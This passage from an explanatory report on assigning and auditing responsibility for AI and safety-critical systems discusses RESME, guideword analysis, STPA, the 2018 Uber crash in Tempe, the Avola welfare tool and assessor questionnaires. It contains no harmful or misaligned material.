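- **Reliance** lists everyone an actor depends on, directly or indirectly. A student sitting an exam relies on the lecturer who writes the paper, for example. The analyst can compare this list with the organisation chart to find people who depend on others they cannot direct.
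- **Criticality** counts how many responsibilities would fail if a particular actor, resource or responsibility were missing.
- **Discharge** works out which responsibilities could still succeed after the analyst switches off parts of the network, such as a person who is ill.

People still have to check for two of the weaknesses that Sommerville described: duplicated duties and duties that nobody has told their holder about. RESME cannot detect either, because neither appears directly in the structure of the network.

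Simpson tested the program on the 2006 emergency plan for the area around the Hunterston nuclear power stations in Scotland. The plan was over 100 pages long, and the resulting model had more than 50 elements. RESME found two responsibilities at the rest centres for evacuees that the plan assigned to nobody: disposing of contaminated clothing, and providing showers and replacement clothes. Because the plan assigned the other duties at the centres, readers could not assume that the local council, which was responsible for activating them, would handle these two.

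The criticality analysis identified the site emergency controller as a critical role. Only the controller or a deputy could declare an off-site emergency, and almost everything else in the plan could start only after that declaration. The plan had no documented alternative if the accident incapacitated the controller, and the 2015 version still lacked one.

The overload warnings needed more interpretation. With the limit set at three responsibilities, RESME flagged five actors. One was the emergency controller, who would probably not be overloaded because the duties come one after another. Strathclyde Police had nine responsibilities, but a large police force can divide them among many officers. The counts also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. An actor whose job is listed as six small tasks will seem busier than one whose equally demanding job is listed as a single large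 task.

This is reasonable evidence that automated checks can find gaps in a long document, but weaker evidence that the gaps matter in practice. Other researchers had watched two exercises based on the plan, but neither included the rest centres, so the missing showers could not have caused trouble. Most of the problems that did occur involved communication between agencies, which the plan covered in little detail. One of the most serious gaps was that the plan relied on the Ministry of Defence for radiation monitoring but did not include it on the distribution list. Simpson noticed this by reading carefully while building the model, without help from the analyses.

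Simpson's other main case was an aircraft system that warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how to avoid one. Unusually, the pilot flying the aircraft held the responsibility to "ensure safe flight", but the model didn't contain enough actors or resources to achieve it. Simpson took this to reflect real life, since pilots answer for the safety of the flight while depending on controllers, equipment and other aircraft. A RACI matrix would have looked complete, with an A marking the pilot as accountable for safe flight.

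An air traffic controller and an airline captain then reviewed the model. Both broadly accepted it but found the difference between "holding" a responsibility and being "required" for one confusing. The captain described the pilot as not having control of safe flight, which was not quite what the diagram meant, because Simpson's notation has no explicit concept of control. The captain's reading is a good argument for recording power separately, because an experienced user looked for it in the diagram and assumed another symbol stood for it.

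The reviewers also found some false alarms. RESME flagged the collision-avoidance unit as overloaded, although its designers had built it to handle many aircraft at once. The captain added that pilots can deal with the most urgent type of alert quite easily, because they can put almost everything else aside. Adding up duties cannot account for this. Two reviewers are too few to establish how often such warnings are useful.

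### When the table goes out of date

A matrix that was correct when the group approved it can be wrong a few months later. Smith and Erwin call this "drift" and consider it natural, because people's ideas about their roles change even when the work does not. They recommend revisiting the matrix periodically, and whenever people start to argue about who decides or blame each other for unfinished work.

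Some roles change much faster than that. The official manual on the collision-avoidance system divides duties between the pilot who is flying and the pilot who is not, and Simpson's first model followed it strictly. The captain explained that the division is more flexible in practice, and that the pilot who is not flying can take over if the other is struggling. A matrix can include a row for this handover, but it cannot show who holds which role at a given moment.

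With AI systems, drift can also come from a software change that alters who controls the system, even if the staff stay the same. If the bank in the constructed example moved its loan model to the vendor's servers, its data scientists might lose the ability to suspend it, but their job titles and matrix entries would not change. It would make sense to review the matrix after each major update or new contract, as well as once a year.

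### Does a clearer division of work lead to better work?

The case for RACI rests on the idea that people work worse when they are unsure what their job involves, a condition that organisational psychologists call role ambiguity. Smith and Erwin list its symptoms, including poor morale, idle time and unbalanced workloads, but do not measure how much damage the ambiguity does or how far a matrix reduces it. Kacianka (2021) observes in *Designing Accountable Systems* that RACI and similar tools do not build on a sophisticated scientific literature, but still considers them important because they help people express how they understand accountability in their organisation.

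Even a strong correlation between role ambiguity and poor performance would not show whether organisations should draw matrices. Unclear duties may cause poor work, but struggling employees may also understand their duties less well, and bad management may cause both problems. A matrix might also leave people as confused as before, particularly if a manager fills it in alone and files it away.

Such findings would be even harder to apply to AI systems. Studies of role ambiguity usually concern how well employees understand their own jobs. The credit officer in the constructed example could fully understand the duty to keep the model up to date and still be unable to make the vendor retrain it. A more useful study would compare similar teams with and without a matrix on how many tasks they missed and how long they took to correct a faulty model.

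## How can a gap in responsibility be traced to a possible harm?

A responsibility map alone does not show whether an unassigned task could cause a minor inconvenience or a death. To find out, analysts have to trace the gap's effects through the system to the people it could affect. Ryan and colleagues suppose that a task goes wrong and work out who would suffer. Another method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the harm and works backwards to the decisions that could lead to it.

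### Following a failed task forwards

Ryan and colleagues recommend that a team of specialists, such as clinicians, software engineers, safety experts and lawyers, carry out the analysis together. The team lists the actors (people, institutions and AI systems), their tasks, and resources such as databases and warnings. It begins with what happens when the system is in use, then works back to the developers and suppliers. Next, it connects everything in a diagram, mainly with four kinds of link:

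- **Responsible for** connects an actor to a task, with a label for the type of responsibility.
- **Uses** connects an actor to a resource or task that they draw on.
- **Subordinate to** shows that one party is under another's authority.
- **Acts as** shows that one party stands in for another.

The "uses" link, which Ryan and colleagues added to the older notation they started from, is what makes tracing possible. A clinician who uses a prediction is exposed to any fault in it, including those from the data the developer used.

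The team then applies guidewords, short prompts for imagining how a task could fail. The technique comes from the chemical industry, where engineers at the company ICI developed a method called HAZOP that tests each step of a process against words such as "early", "late" and "never". Lock, Storer and Sommerville (2009), in *Responsibility Modelling for Risk Analysis*, adapted it to responsibilities. Ryan and colleagues use seven guidewords. The examples below imagine a self-driving test car whose software has the task of warning the driver about pedestrians:

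| Guideword | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The software warns about some pedestrians but not others |
| Misassigned | The task belongs to software that cannot recognise pedestrians reliably |
| Overloaded | The software has more objects to track than it can handle |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Two systems give the driver different warnings |
| Missing | No warning comes |
| Early, late or out of order | The warning comes when the car can no longer stop |
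| Incorrect | The warning gives the wrong location |

For each failure, the team follows the links to see what happens next. If a warning comes late, the driver who uses it will probably intervene late, and the car may hit someone. The software would then have helped to cause the collision, but only the driver could face blame or punishment. If the team thinks of a remedy, it adds it to the diagram as a new task, which must be assigned to someone.

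The list has no guideword for a task whose holder doesn't know about it or has no backup. Sommerville described both weaknesses, and the team should ask about them separately. It should also be careful about where in the diagram it attaches a guideword, because this can change who is answerable. Lock and colleagues point out that "the equipment is allocated too late" and "the equipment is used too late" may have the same consequence but differ in who is answerable. It would be unfair to hold someone answerable for not using equipment in time if they received it too late, though perhaps not if they had it in time.

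### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

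The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. For the next second, the system did not brake for the hazard or give an alert. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

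Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported.

Ryan and colleagues listed the failures that contributed to the crash beside their legal outcomes. The table below adds how the accident report classified each one:

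| Failure | Party | Place in the accident report | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not watching the road | Safety driver | Probable cause | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of drivers' attention | Uber | Contributing factor | Not tested |
| Inadequate risk assessment | Uber | Contributing factor | Not tested |
| Poor safety culture | Uber | Underlying reason for Uber's contributing failures | Not tested |
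| Switching off Volvo's automatic braking | Uber | Increased the risk, but not in the statement of causes | Not tested |
| Weak government oversight of testing | Regulators and lawmakers | Contributing factor (Arizona's transportation department) | None |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Pedestrian | Contributing factor | None |

Four of the seven failures were Uber's, but only the safety driver, Vasquez, was convicted. This does not prove that the conviction was unfair. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have used an alert that came 0.2 seconds before the impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, not to wait for an alert, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

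The same report calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that seems to be working. Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the remaining driver, but Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were following procedures.

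Vasquez could have prevented this collision, and Uber could have made such collisions less likely by keeping the second driver or changing the software. Fortune also reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The accident report could not have established who was liable, because the NTSB does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over an accident. Ryan and colleagues regret that, because Uber settled, no court answered important questions about civil liability for AI systems.

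In their diagram, poor risk assessment leads to poor performance by the driving system, then to a late warning and a late intervention. "Late" arguably understates the problem with the warning, because Uber had designed the system to give no alert during the one-second delay and relied on the driver to notice the danger unaided. The guideword "missing" would fit better and would lead a team to ask who had approved a design without an earlier warning.

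Ryan and colleagues also judge that Uber was morally responsible for its safety culture, but only causally responsible for the inadequate risk assessment. They reason that the failure may not have been voluntary, because there was pressure to deliver and the company discouraged staff from raising safety concerns. That might excuse individual employees, but it is a poor excuse for the company that discouraged them. The public documents do not name the individuals, so the diagram shows Uber as a single actor and cannot separate the company from its employees.

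Ryan and colleagues had read the accident report before they drew the Tempe diagram. The case therefore shows that their method can organise known failures, but not that it would have predicted them.

Lock and colleagues' main example has the same weakness, because they built their responsibility model after the event. They observed Scotland's 2007 elections, in which machines counted the paper ballots for the first time. Party officials had traditionally kept their own rough count as a check against corruption, but they discovered on the day itself that the machines were too fast for them to follow. Lock and colleagues believe that a responsibility model could have revealed this problem beforehand.

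### The diabetes tool

Ryan and colleagues' other case is a better test of foresight, because they analysed the diabetes prediction tool while still developing it. The tool rates a patient's risk of complications over the next six months and shows which items in the patient's data, such as body mass index, most influenced the rating.

They applied the guideword "insufficient" to the task of maintaining the patient records, and followed the problem to the patient:

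1. Staff at many clinics leave values out of the records, or the records include too few patients from some groups.
2. The developer uses these records to train the tool and does not fully compensate for what is missing.
3. The tool performs poorly for patients like those missing from the data.
4. The clinician uses a misleading prediction when choosing a treatment.
5. The patient receives the wrong treatment.

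The software used to build the tool could cause harm in a similar way. Developers often rely on general-purpose libraries to process data and train models. These libraries may not be designed for safety-critical work, and the developer may not have access to their source code or documentation. Testing the finished tool would not reveal every bug, partly because patients vary so much. An undetected bug could affect both the prediction and its explanation. The analysis showed that no one was yet responsible for checking these software tools.

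Ryan and colleagues published an extract of their analysis with seven problems and a remedy for each. Most of the extra work falls to the clinician:

| Problem | Remedy | Who does the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools of unknown quality | Assess the tools | Still to be assigned |
| Gaps in the training data | Assess the data and compensate where possible | Developer |
| Inconsistent or misleading predictions | Use the explanation; follow patients' progress | Mainly the clinician |
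| A wrong prediction affects the clinician's decision | Use the explanation; follow patients' progress; put clinical expertise first | Mainly the clinician |
| A correct prediction conflicts with the clinician's view | The same | Mainly the clinician |
| The clinician recommends the wrong treatment | Talk to the patient; use the explanation; put clinical expertise first | Clinician |
| The explanation adds little | Talk to the patient; put clinical expertise first | Clinician |

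Some of these remedies are weak. Four rely on the explanation, which may be of little use, according to the last row. For example, it might show the same influences in similar proportions whether the patient's risk is high or low. And when the tool is right and the clinician is wrong, putting clinical expertise first would preserve the mistake.

The clinician also needs time for these tasks. Ryan and colleagues recognise that the extra work could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that a tool meant to help clinicians may increase their burden of risk. A team that finds this should label the clinician's new list of tasks "overloaded" and look for remedies from others. For instance, the developer could identify the groups for whom the tool is unreliable and make it withhold predictions for them.

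This case shows that the method can find missing tasks before an accident, but not how many it overlooks. Ryan and colleagues say they still need to show that the method finds real safety problems and helps to fix them. So far they have relied mainly on expert and peer review. Causing an accident to test the method would be unethical, but if the tool is ever involved in one, they suggest checking whether the diagram had included the relevant problem.

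### Working backwards with STPA

STPA treats accidents as failures of control. A component can work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident, if the people and machines controlling the system give the wrong commands or lack the information to give the right ones. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is a guide to using the method on real projects. It has four steps, illustrated here with the Tempe car:

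1. **Identify the losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to something that people value, such as a pedestrian's life. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a loss, such as the car getting too close to a pedestrian.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what controls each part of the system. Arrows pointing down are commands, which STPA calls control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback.
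3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks when giving it, or failing to give it, would create a hazard.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** These explain why a controller might act unsafely. It may have a faulty rule for making decisions, or a false picture of the situation because its feedback is wrong or missing.

The analyst can then turn the results into safety constraints, for which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the pattern "Controller X shall not allow A". Analysts can apply the method to a system already in use, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that starting early can influence the design and reduce the need for later repairs.

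Unsafe control actions have to be specific. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, gives the example of a computer that commands a car to shift into "park" while it is moving. The same command would be harmless in a stationary car, so the analyst has to record the circumstances as well as the command. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which for the Tempe car's brakes might be:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
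|---|---|
| Not given | The driving system does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Given | The system brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, with another car close behind |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system brakes when it can no longer avoid the pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or applied for too long | The system releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front of the car |

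Uber added the one-second delay to address the danger in the second row, but the delay worsened the danger in the third. An analyst who examined all four rows together would have had good reason to ask whether the driver could make up for the lost second.

The control structure also shows where a controller lacks feedback. Uber instructed its safety drivers to watch the road, so in STPA's terms it was their controller. The camera in the car could have shown whether they obeyed, but Uber rarely checked, so it had little idea what they were doing. Vasquez lacked feedback too. She could take control of the car at any moment, but the system did not alert her when it detected an emergency.

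Two controllers can also give conflicting orders. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, and Uber's system could also operate the brakes. Uber said the two were incompatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA, and it switched off Volvo's. This removed the possible conflict but also a backup, which the NTSB found Uber had not fully replaced. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving.

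STPA is most useful for the power-to-change column of a responsibility map, because it records who can give a command and what they need to know to give it well. It does not establish who must answer for the result. To find someone who must answer for a result but has no power to change it, an analyst would have to add the answerable party to each part of the control structure.

### When the software gives the orders

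In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. The first was a model from a Dutch hospital that estimates premature babies' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The second was a Canadian project to let software choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a group of image generators that artists use to plan videos. Rismani and colleagues examined several stages of each system's development and use, and drew nine control diagrams in all.

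They found that the basic steps still worked, but the same software could occupy different positions in the control structure. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis alarm, they are in control and the alarm is only feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm becomes a command and the software moves above the doctors in the diagram, even though its code is unchanged. The insulin software would go further and adjust doses without a person approving each one.

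A responsibility map should reflect how people use a system, not just what its makers call it. The label "decision support" suggests that the doctor decides, but if the doctor must act on the software's alarm, the doctor might still answer for a decision that the software largely made.

Rismani and colleagues also found missing feedback between teams. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier for its own purposes, so they have no easy way to ask about problems or request corrections. In the image-generator case, an analyst sent safety requirements for the data to a product manager, who passed them to the data scientists. The diagram had no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst, which suggested that nobody was properly checking the data's quality.

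The sepsis case shows why such contact matters. The model is supposed to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it, but some hospital data exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on that data could appear to predict the disease while actually detecting the doctor's suspicion. One explanation for errors in preparing the data was that the data team had not asked doctors what to collect.

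If a baby received the wrong diagnosis, Rismani and colleagues could use the diagrams to trace several possible causes. The data might have lacked relevant cases, the developers might have trained the model badly, or the doctor might have misunderstood the alarm. Several causes could contribute at once, so finding one would not rule out the others. Too many false alarms could also lead doctors to ignore the true ones.

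They identified one type of scenario they consider particular to AI, in which a model's abilities or uses change after retraining or an update but the safeguards stay the same. Like a RACI matrix, the analysis therefore needs revisiting after such changes, which takes time and expertise.

The study shows that STPA can describe AI systems, but it did not compare STPA with another method or check its predictions against real accidents. The sepsis model was running in the background without influencing care, so the analysis had to assume how doctors would use it. The results also depend on the analyst's choices, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work separately and compare their lists. They also acknowledge that diagrams of commands and feedback poorly represent people who make decisions together.

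### Turning a gap into a requirement

Once a team has found a gap, it needs to specify what should change. Software engineers call such a specification a requirement. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents a table for finding gaps in systems that use generative AI and turning them into requirements.

They classify a system by how often people can intervene and how well they can understand its reasoning. This gives four patterns:

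- **Co-generation:** people can intervene often and understand the reasoning.
- **Blind steering:** people can intervene often but cannot see the reasoning.
- **Review and approve:** people have little control during generation but can understand the output and check it afterwards.
- **Autonomous generation:** people have little control and little insight.

The table pairs these patterns with five human roles. An operator controls the system directly, a reviewer approves its output, a coordinator oversees the process, a maintainer corrects faults and an auditor checks compliance afterwards. Each cell contains a likely gap:

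| Role | Co-generation | Blind steering | Review and approve | Autonomous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Unsure when to intervene | Intervenes without understanding the system | Answers for results without power to influence them | Answers for processes they cannot see |
| Reviewer | Repeats other people's checks | Approves results without enough information | Relies on incomplete or unreliable evidence | Approves results they cannot modify |
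| Coordinator | Has unclear limits to their authority | Cannot see enough to assign responsibility | Unclear who must respond to a problem | Several people share responsibility but nobody accepts it |
| Maintainer | Updates lag behind use | Fixes faults without knowing their cause | Hears about problems late | Acts only after harm |
| Auditor | Cannot trace repeated revisions | Has incomplete records | Finds violations but cannot intervene | Accountability comes only after the consequences |

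Mao and colleagues illustrate the table with an imagined law firm whose AI assistant examines contracts and suggests revisions. The assistant works with little human control and its reasoning is hard to follow, so it belongs under "autonomous generation". The paralegal who checks the suggestions is a reviewer, and the senior lawyer who oversees the process is a coordinator.

The team then sets a goal, that somebody should review every revision using evidence they can trace. It assigns parts of the goal to the paralegal and the assistant, and asks what could prevent each from succeeding. The main obstacle is that the paralegal cannot tell why the assistant suggested a change. This leads to four requirements:

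- The assistant must show its sources, its confidence and a summary of its reasoning.
- The paralegal must check that the evidence supports each change before approving it.
- The assistant must keep detailed logs.
- The senior lawyer must audit the logs periodically.

These improvements do not fully close the gaps in the table. The reviewer's gap is a lack of authority to modify results, yet the paralegal in the example can already modify them and mainly lacks information. The coordinator's gap is that nobody accepts responsibility for the outcome, and periodic audits would not settle who answers for a bad clause that gets through. The firm would need another requirement to name this person and give them the power to suspend the assistant. Two of the four requirements also add work, as in the diabetes case, so the firm would have to provide time for it.

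Mao and colleagues tested their approach on 24 people, 17 of them students. Each participant analysed one imaginary medical system with an ordinary method and another with the table and its steps. Participants generally preferred the new approach, and it took only about a minute and a half longer on average. Two experts, who did not know which method had produced each analysis, rated the new analyses as more consistent, with an average score of 4.46 out of 5 compared with 3.67. But the average score for completeness hardly changed, rising from 3.63 to 3.67. The table seems to help people organise their reasoning, but there is little evidence that it helps them find more gaps. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because participants used the new approach second.

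The study used written scenarios, which lack the deadlines and office politics of a real company. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that even an organisation with transparent documents can shift liability for an AI system's errors onto a designated human reviewer. In the law firm, that reviewer would probably be the paralegal.

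## What do questionnaires and workshops find that documents leave out?

The law firm's documents might show that a paralegal approves every contract change, but not that the paralegal has only ten minutes for each contract. To learn that, assessors have to ask the paralegal, which they do through workshops, interviews and written questionnaires.

### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

Some Dutch cities publish an algorithm register, a public list of the software they use in their services. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one entry in the register of a city they do not name, to find out how much such a register reveals. The entry describes Avola, a tool that a contractor called Bizzomate developed to help caseworkers decide who is entitled to welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its makers derived from the welfare laws rather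 than learning from data, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

The eight participants were four municipal staff, two employees of the municipal ombudsman (who mediates disputes between residents and the city) and two people from civil society organisations. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff, held a first workshop about the register with the other four, and drafted a map of Avola and the bodies that oversee it.

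Six of the eight, two from each group, then corrected this map in two three-hour workshops. Each person worked alone for 40 minutes with a large printed copy and a worksheet of 11 questions, then compared notes with the others for another 40. The worksheet asked them to place themselves on the map, list what was missing, note any assumptions they had made and say what the map left out about complaints. The researchers merged the six maps into one, with a different colour for each group, and applied STPA, a hazard analysis method that works backwards from a harm.

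The municipal staff mainly added the people at the top of the hierarchy. They explained that the city's aldermen, who are senior local politicians, had commissioned both Avola and the register. The aldermen receive the results of risk assessments and can reject a system before the city starts using it. On a responsibility map, this would put them in the power-to-change column.

The civil society participants added ways to complain that the register did not mention, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also had many questions. The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but not who had carried out the assessments, what they had found or whether the results still applied to the current version. The participants also could not tell whom Bizzomate answered to.

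The ombudsman's staff added the least, only some counsellors and youth support organisations that residents could turn to. They doubted that mapping suited their work. One said that the ombudsman is concerned with "the human interest" and the map with systems, which is "a completely different way of thinking". The other pointed out that the meeting between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. But one of them suggested that Avola's checks against government records might fail because the records were out of date. The researchers built a failure scenario around this.

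### How a complaint could lead nowhere

Another scenario concerns what happens after a resident wrongly loses a benefit:

1. The resident complains to the city, which passes the complaint to the right department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case.
2. The caseworker deals with that case alone. Nobody compares complaints to see whether Avola keeps making the same mistake.
3. Since nobody has noticed a pattern, nobody asks Bizzomate for a correction.
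4. Bizzomate leaves the faulty rule in place, and the next resident in the same position gets the same wrong answer.

A RACI matrix with a row for "handling complaints" would look complete here, because every complaint has a caseworker, but it would leave out the task of looking for patterns across complaints.

The first step comes from an interview, but the other steps are a hypothesis. The city's fundamental-rights assessment shows that the city did not track error rates. When asked how it measured errors, the respondent wrote that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Bizzomate received incident reports, but one participant could not tell whether these described residents' cases or only technical faults. A caseworker or a developer could probably have settled this, but the study included neither. De Troya and colleagues left out the developers because their study was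 mainly about the register, and they acknowledge that Bizzomate may have tested Avola rigorously.

Some of the evidence also came from a document, the fundamental-rights assessment, which the city let the researchers read. Their interview questions quote it as stating that tools for monitoring and accountability were missing or unfinished. Anyone could have learned this if the assessment had been published. The study therefore shows that people can add a lot to a brief public register, but not how much they could add to a city's full records. The mapping workshops also had only two people from each group, so it is hard to tell a group's view from one person's interests.

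### Interviews built on an empty matrix

The Avola participants corrected a map that someone else had drawn, whereas *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a blank matrix. Its method is for outside assessors who examine both an AI system and how an organisation built it. The matrix has a row for each of six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. Its five columns run from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use. The researchers left the cells blank because the division of responsibility differs from system to system.

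The assessor uses the matrix to decide whom to question most closely about which stage. The assessor asks everyone some of the same questions, including what responsibility their role had at a given stage and how they think responsibilities should be allocated. Leaders also have to explain who is monitoring the system and what would make them shut it down. The assessor then collects data, code and documents, and grades the system and the process behind it. One of the four overall grades means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

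Kim and colleagues tried the interviews on two systems. They spoke to four people at a large company about a tool for tagging business documents, and to seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance.

The company's designer recalled "building something that no one was asking for". The developers had not properly consulted the intended users at the start, the tool was unpopular in testing, and the company never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

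The interviews also showed that one person often had several roles. Three people at the housing agency were each designer, developer and deployer. If a matrix has a separate row for each role, readers could think that one team checks another's work when the same people do all of it.

In these trials, the researchers did not collect the data, test results or documentation that could have confirmed what people told them. Some answers depended on old memories. The housing project had gone through three successive teams, and one interviewee said earlier stages "felt a little messy" in their mind. Kim and colleagues recommend starting early, while the people who made the decisions are still there to explain them.

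### A questionnaire with 320 questions

A company that buys AI services from dozens of suppliers can ask them to complete a standard questionnaire, since interviewing people for an hour or two each would be impractical. One example is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes security standards. According to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, it has 320 questions and is based on a catalogue of 247 controls, or protective measures. A typical question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" Suppliers can justify their answers and provide evidence.

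The catalogue also records who normally owns each control. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* describes the first version, in which some controls belonged to the model provider, some to the customer and some to both. ComplyDog's *What is the CAIQ questionnaire* explains that the Alliance's older questionnaire for cloud services goes further by letting a supplier describe which part of a control it owns and which the customer owns, so that neither assumes the other has dealt with it.

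The example below is invented and divides a control in the same way as the cloud questionnaire:

| Part of the answer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do you warn customers before changing the model? |
| Answer | Yes |
| Owner | Shared |
| Supplier's part | Sends a notice 14 days before each change |
| Customer's part | Tests the new version on its own cases and decides whether to accept it |
| Evidence | The last three notices |

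If the bank with the loan model received this answer, the most useful line would be the one describing the customer's part. The supplier's "yes" is true, but it covers only half of the control. Unless someone at the bank reads the notices and tests each new version, the other half is not carried out. The bank might not have noticed this if the supplier had written only "shared". For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise customers to define the boundary between their own controls and the provider's.

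Such an answer names a company as the owner, so the bank still has to find out which person does the work. The questionnaire is also usually a self-assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance keeps a public registry where suppliers can post their own answers at Level 1, as the maker of an insurance product did in *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025). Level 2 requires a third-party audit. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to look for formal approval by senior managers and to check that someone is responsible for maintaining each policy.

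### What experts think the division should be

In workshops, interviews and supplier questionnaires, people answer questions about a system they know. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead surveyed experts on who should deal with the risks of AI in general. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

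For each of 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-assisted weapons, the experts rated seven types of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations), users, and other people the AI affects. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly.

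The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance bodies the same for most of them. People affected by AI usually had a median of 2 or 3. But for vulnerability, users and affected people scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. One expert argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Saeri and colleagues compare this to aviation, where passengers are the most vulnerable but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing crashes. They add that aviation has liability rules and mandatory standards to make the responsible parties act, while AI has few.

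MIT's *Responsibility* web page shows the ratings as a grid of risks and actors. A company can read down the column for its own type to see what the experts expect of it.

Each rating from Saeri and colleagues' expert panel combines three things: whether an actor ought to address the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A developer might get a 5 because it caused a problem or because it is best placed to solve it. A responsibility map would put these in different columns, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate them. The panel was not representative, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America and some had volunteered. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk varied from 34 to 163.

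More data might not resolve the remaining disagreements. Saeri and colleagues think that disputes about responsibility are largely about values, such as how much to blame a distant cause.

### Ten questions for an assessor

The following questions apply to a particular system. The fifth is adapted from Kim and colleagues' protocol, the eighth comes from the problem in the Avola study, and the tenth is based on the *Responsible AI Worksheet*, a planning form for organisations adopting AI.

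| Question | Gap or weakness it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1. Who did this task the last time it was due? | A task with no doer, or a doer the documents do not name |
| 2. Who does it when that person is away? | No backup |
| 3. If it went wrong, who would have to explain why, and do they know that? | No answerable party, or one whom nobody has told |
| 4. Who may halt the system, and how would you reach them tonight? | Nobody with the power to stop it, or several people who might each wait for another |
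| 5. What would make you halt it? | A power that its holder has no agreed reason to use |
| 6. When did you last ask for a change to the system or its data, and what happened? | Someone who is answerable without the power to change the outcome |
| 7. Who could change the system without your finding out? | Power without answerability |
| 8. After a complaint is closed, who looks for others like it? | Errors that nobody reports to the people who could correct them |
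| 9. Which tasks do you think the supplier does? (Ask the supplier the same about you.) | Tasks that both sides do, or that each leaves to the other |
| 10. Whom does the system affect who is missing from this conversation? | Harm that none of the people present would notice |

Several of the questions are about the last time something happened. People can often recite a rule they have never followed, but it is harder to invent a date, a colleague's name and a result. If nobody has looked at the model's errors, it is still easy to say yes to "Do you review the model's errors?" but harder to answer "What did you find in last month's errors?"

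Questions need to be worded to suit the person answering them. A housing worker in Kim and colleagues' trial struggled with questions that were far from how they usually think, and thought people in need of housing might not understand them at all. An applicant who is baffled by "Who is accountable for monitoring?" could easily say whom they called when the system refused them, and whether that person could do anything about it.

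### Why people may not give the full picture

In Sommerville's hospital study, staff told researchers who had watched them work that nurses held beds back. An auditor asking "Do nurses update the database promptly?" from a form might well have got a different answer, especially if the nurses' managers were going to read it. Interviewing people separately and promising to leave names off their answers may help, though in a team of three, colleagues will probably guess who said what.

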